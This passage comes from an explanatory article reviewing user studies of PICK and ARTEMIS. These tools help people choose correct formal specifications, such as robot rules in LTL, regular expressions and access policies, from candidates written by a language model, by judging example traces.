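| Red is on for zero or more states, then off for good | 7 | 16 | 1.6 (p = 0.25) | 1.2 (p = 0.83) |
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | 3 | 8 | 0.5 (p = 0.07) | 0.6 (p = 0.39) |

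Across all participants, including those who got the problem wrong, the medians were 13, 10 and 8 judgments.

Most of the overall advantage comes from the first problem. On the third, the PICK users did worse than the trained participants, though not significantly. The third result is a little discouraging for robotics, where many rules have the form "whenever this happens, do that".

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether PICK users did at most 10 percentage points worse than trained participants. They could rule out a larger gap on the first problem against both earlier studies, and on the second problem against the 2022 study. The other three comparisons were inconclusive. PICK passed easily when they combined the problems, but combining them obscures the weak result on the third. The combined test also treats the 150 answers as independent, although each person gave three.

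### How fair is the comparison with trained people?

The two groups did different tasks. The earlier participants had to write a formula from scratch, whereas the PICK users always had the correct one among their candidates. Choosing a candidate at random would have been right about 20% of the time on average.

Writing formulas is also much harder than judging traces. Greenman and colleagues tested embedded systems students, who judged most traces correctly. But only 34% of the formulas the students wrote were correct after reading a textbook, and 37% after a lecture. The students might well have beaten the crowdworkers if they had also used PICK, but no trained group used it.

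These students were probably also the 2024 comparison group. Two answers from each of the 31 who had only read the textbook and three from each of the 24 who had also attended the lecture would make exactly 134. If so, "LTL-trained" overstates their training. By contrast, the 2023 class in a course on self-programming agents got 92% of its answers right on an LTL questionnaire that included writing formulas. Whether PICK brings beginners up to the level of trained people therefore depends a good deal on which trained people they are compared with.

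The earlier participants also took part in different years and settings, some of them for homework, so differences in motivation or ability could explain part of the gap. The PICK users had essentially no knowledge of LTL, according to a 2026 talk by Prasad and colleagues, but the researchers had screened out anyone without programming experience or some familiarity with Boolean logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"). Many people who work alongside robots would have failed that screening.

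The comparison is still useful for someone who just needs a correct formula, because they could get one by writing it or by using PICK. But the result can't show that beginners understand LTL formulas, since they didn't read any.

### Why 44% of the answers were still wrong

The correct formula gets a downvote whenever the user rejects a trace it allows or accepts a trace it forbids. Two such mistakes eliminate it unless the user goes back and corrects one, which participants could do but rarely did.

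Making fewer than two mistakes in 14 judgments is demanding. Someone who judges each trace correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, has only about a 58% chance of doing so. At 95% accuracy, the chance rises to about 85%. The study's overall score of 56% is therefore compatible with participants judging most individual traces correctly.

Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a person who misunderstands the English sentence may make the same mistake repeatedly. For example, a trace in which red never comes on satisfies "whenever red is on, blue is on then or later", because the rule only applies when red is on. Someone who assumes that red has to come on will reject all such traces, and PICK will drop the correct formula after two of these rejections. Prasad and colleagues don't report whether this happened, but it could have contributed to the poor result on the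 third problem.

They also don't report how many of the 66 wrong answers ended with no formula and how many with an incorrect one. The difference matters because a user with no formula knows there is a problem, while a user with an incorrect formula may trust it more after judging a dozen examples.

### Reading formal text compared with judging examples

Two parallel studies compare the methods more directly, because people had the same candidates whichever method they used. One study used regular expressions, patterns that define what text a program accepts, such as a valid date. The other used access-control policies, which define who may do what with a file or device. In each study, 50 people chose by reading the candidates, 50 used PICK with the candidates visible, and 50 used PICK with them hidden.

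| Problem | Read the list | PICK, candidates visible | PICK, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regular expressions** | | | |
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60%* | 72%* |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84%* |
| Dates | 26% | 70%* | 66%* |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| **Access policies** | | | |
| Accounting | 40% | 66%* | 70%* |
| Grading | 46% | 68%* | 66% |
| Technology | 46% | 60% | 64% |

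*Significantly better than reading the list (p < 0.05).

The PICK users did better in all 14 comparisons, and significantly better in eight. Averaged across the problems, accuracy rose from 40% to 64% or 70% for regular expressions and from 44% to 65% or 67% for policies. Prasad and colleagues collected some of the data in separate sessions and don't say they assigned people to groups at random, so the groups may have differed somewhat. Still, these studies are much better evidence for PICK than the comparison with people who wrote LTL.

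The first problem shows how examples can help. The words had to contain only a and b, have at least two letters, and have a b in every even position. In the group that read the list, 19 people chose this expression:

`((a|b)b)+`

The expression accepts one or more pairs of letters, each ending in b, so it wrongly rejects every word with an odd number of letters. A reader can easily miss this, but someone who sees the word "aba" can check that its second letter is b and accept it, which counts against the expression. People experienced with the notation made such mistakes too. Thirteen members of the list group regularly used regular expressions, and none of them got both this problem and the dates problem right.

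The dates problem had no correct candidate, so the right outcome was to eliminate them all. This case is important because a language model may produce only wrong formulas. However, PICK's voting rules make this outcome fairly easy to reach by accident. A person who accepted and rejected dates at random would usually give every candidate two downvotes before any got four upvotes, and so be scored as correct. PICK users also did well on problems that had a correct candidate, so they weren't answering at random. But the scores of 66% and 70% probably overstate how many people recognized what was wrong with the dates.

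In the policy study, PICK users were two to four times as likely as the list group to end up with no policy. Prasad and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test its significance. If the pattern is real, some of PICK's failures are safer than the list group's, because people who read the list more often chose a wrong policy that looked nearly right.

### Does it help to see the formulas as well?

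Prasad and colleagues found no significant difference on any of the seven problems between people who could see the candidates and people who couldn't. But with 50 people per group, the studies could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more on a single problem. On the times problem, people did 18 points better when the candidates were hidden, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.065). Showing the formal text could therefore still help or hurt enough to matter.

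In the regular expression study, 44 of the 50 people in each PICK group rated the list as somewhat or very useful, or expected it to be. An experienced user may have good reasons to want the list, such as choosing the shorter of two equivalent formulas. No group in the LTL study saw the formulas, so the finding covers only the other two notations.

### Recognizing a bad example instead of inventing one

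In the 2024 grid-game experiment, drawing paths before judging a specification did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Judging supplied traces might work better because the software finds the edge cases and the person only has to recognize them. Prasad and colleagues similarly argue that recognition is generally easier than generation.

PICK users also compare each trace with what they want, while the people who drew paths first had to interpret a specification. Showing two traces side by side may also help, because research on learning suggests that people notice features more easily when they compare similar cases.

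This explanation is only a hypothesis. The experiments differed in many other ways, and the 2024 participants judged one given specification, while PICK users looked for the best of several. A direct test would give three groups the same robot specifications. The first group would draw paths, the second would judge allowed paths chosen at random, and the third would judge paths chosen to expose differences between specifications. If the third group did best, the choice of examples would probably be the reason.

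Even well-chosen examples can miss a requirement that none of the candidates contains. Recall the delivery robot that can deliver only one parcel at a time, and these two candidate rules:

```
G (pickup ⇒ F deliver)
G (pickup ⇒ X (¬pickup U deliver))
```

The first rule allows the robot to pick up two parcels and deliver only one, while the second requires a delivery before the next pickup. With both candidates, PICK could show the trace "pick up, pick up, deliver, wait", and the user could reject it. If the language model had written only variants of the first rule, PICK wouldn't specifically search for that trace. The trace might still appear by chance, because PICK keeps showing examples until a candidate has enough support, but the user couldn't count on seeing it.

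The examples also have to be easy to judge. LTL traces of two or three states are often enough to separate the candidate formulas Prasad and colleagues used, and a few colored lights are easy to take in. A robot's path through a busy warehouse might involve dozens of steps and several moving people, and the study didn't test examples that complex.

### ARTEMIS and its simulated user

*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a system designed to reduce the number and complexity of the traces a person has to judge. A language model splits a requirement into parts and translates each part into a restricted form of English with an exact meaning in temporal logic. The user first confirms that the split preserves the original meaning, then judges traces for one part at a time.

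One example concerns an autopilot that has to respond when a sensor exceeds its limit. ARTEMIS can use separate questions to determine whether the rule applies only the first time or every time, and whether the response has to be immediate. The traces for the second question show only the response, so the user doesn't have to track the sensor as well.

ARTEMIS also chooses traces that eliminate about half of the remaining candidates, whichever answer the user gives. In the autopilot example, three traces are enough to narrow nine candidates to one. An older system, LTLTalk, compares candidates two at a time and could need eight traces. Across requirements for products such as medical ventilators, aircraft and robots, ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 traces, while LTLTalk needed up to 93.

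Mendoza and colleagues obtained these results without human participants, by simulating the user with a program that accepted or rejected each trace according to an expert's formula. The results therefore don't account for people misreading traces or getting tired. They also added the experts' formulas to the candidates, which ensured that a suitable one was always available. On its own, the language model failed to produce a suitable formula for 14% of the requirements, even after up to 1,000 attempts.

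A real person's mistakes could do more damage in ARTEMIS than in PICK, because ARTEMIS drops a candidate after a single conflicting answer. A person who judges 90% of traces correctly would have only about a 31% chance of judging 11 traces without a mistake. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which concerns computer programs in general, proposes asking users multiple-choice questions instead of having them label examples. PICK's second downvote is a simpler precaution that requires more judgments but allows the user one mistake.
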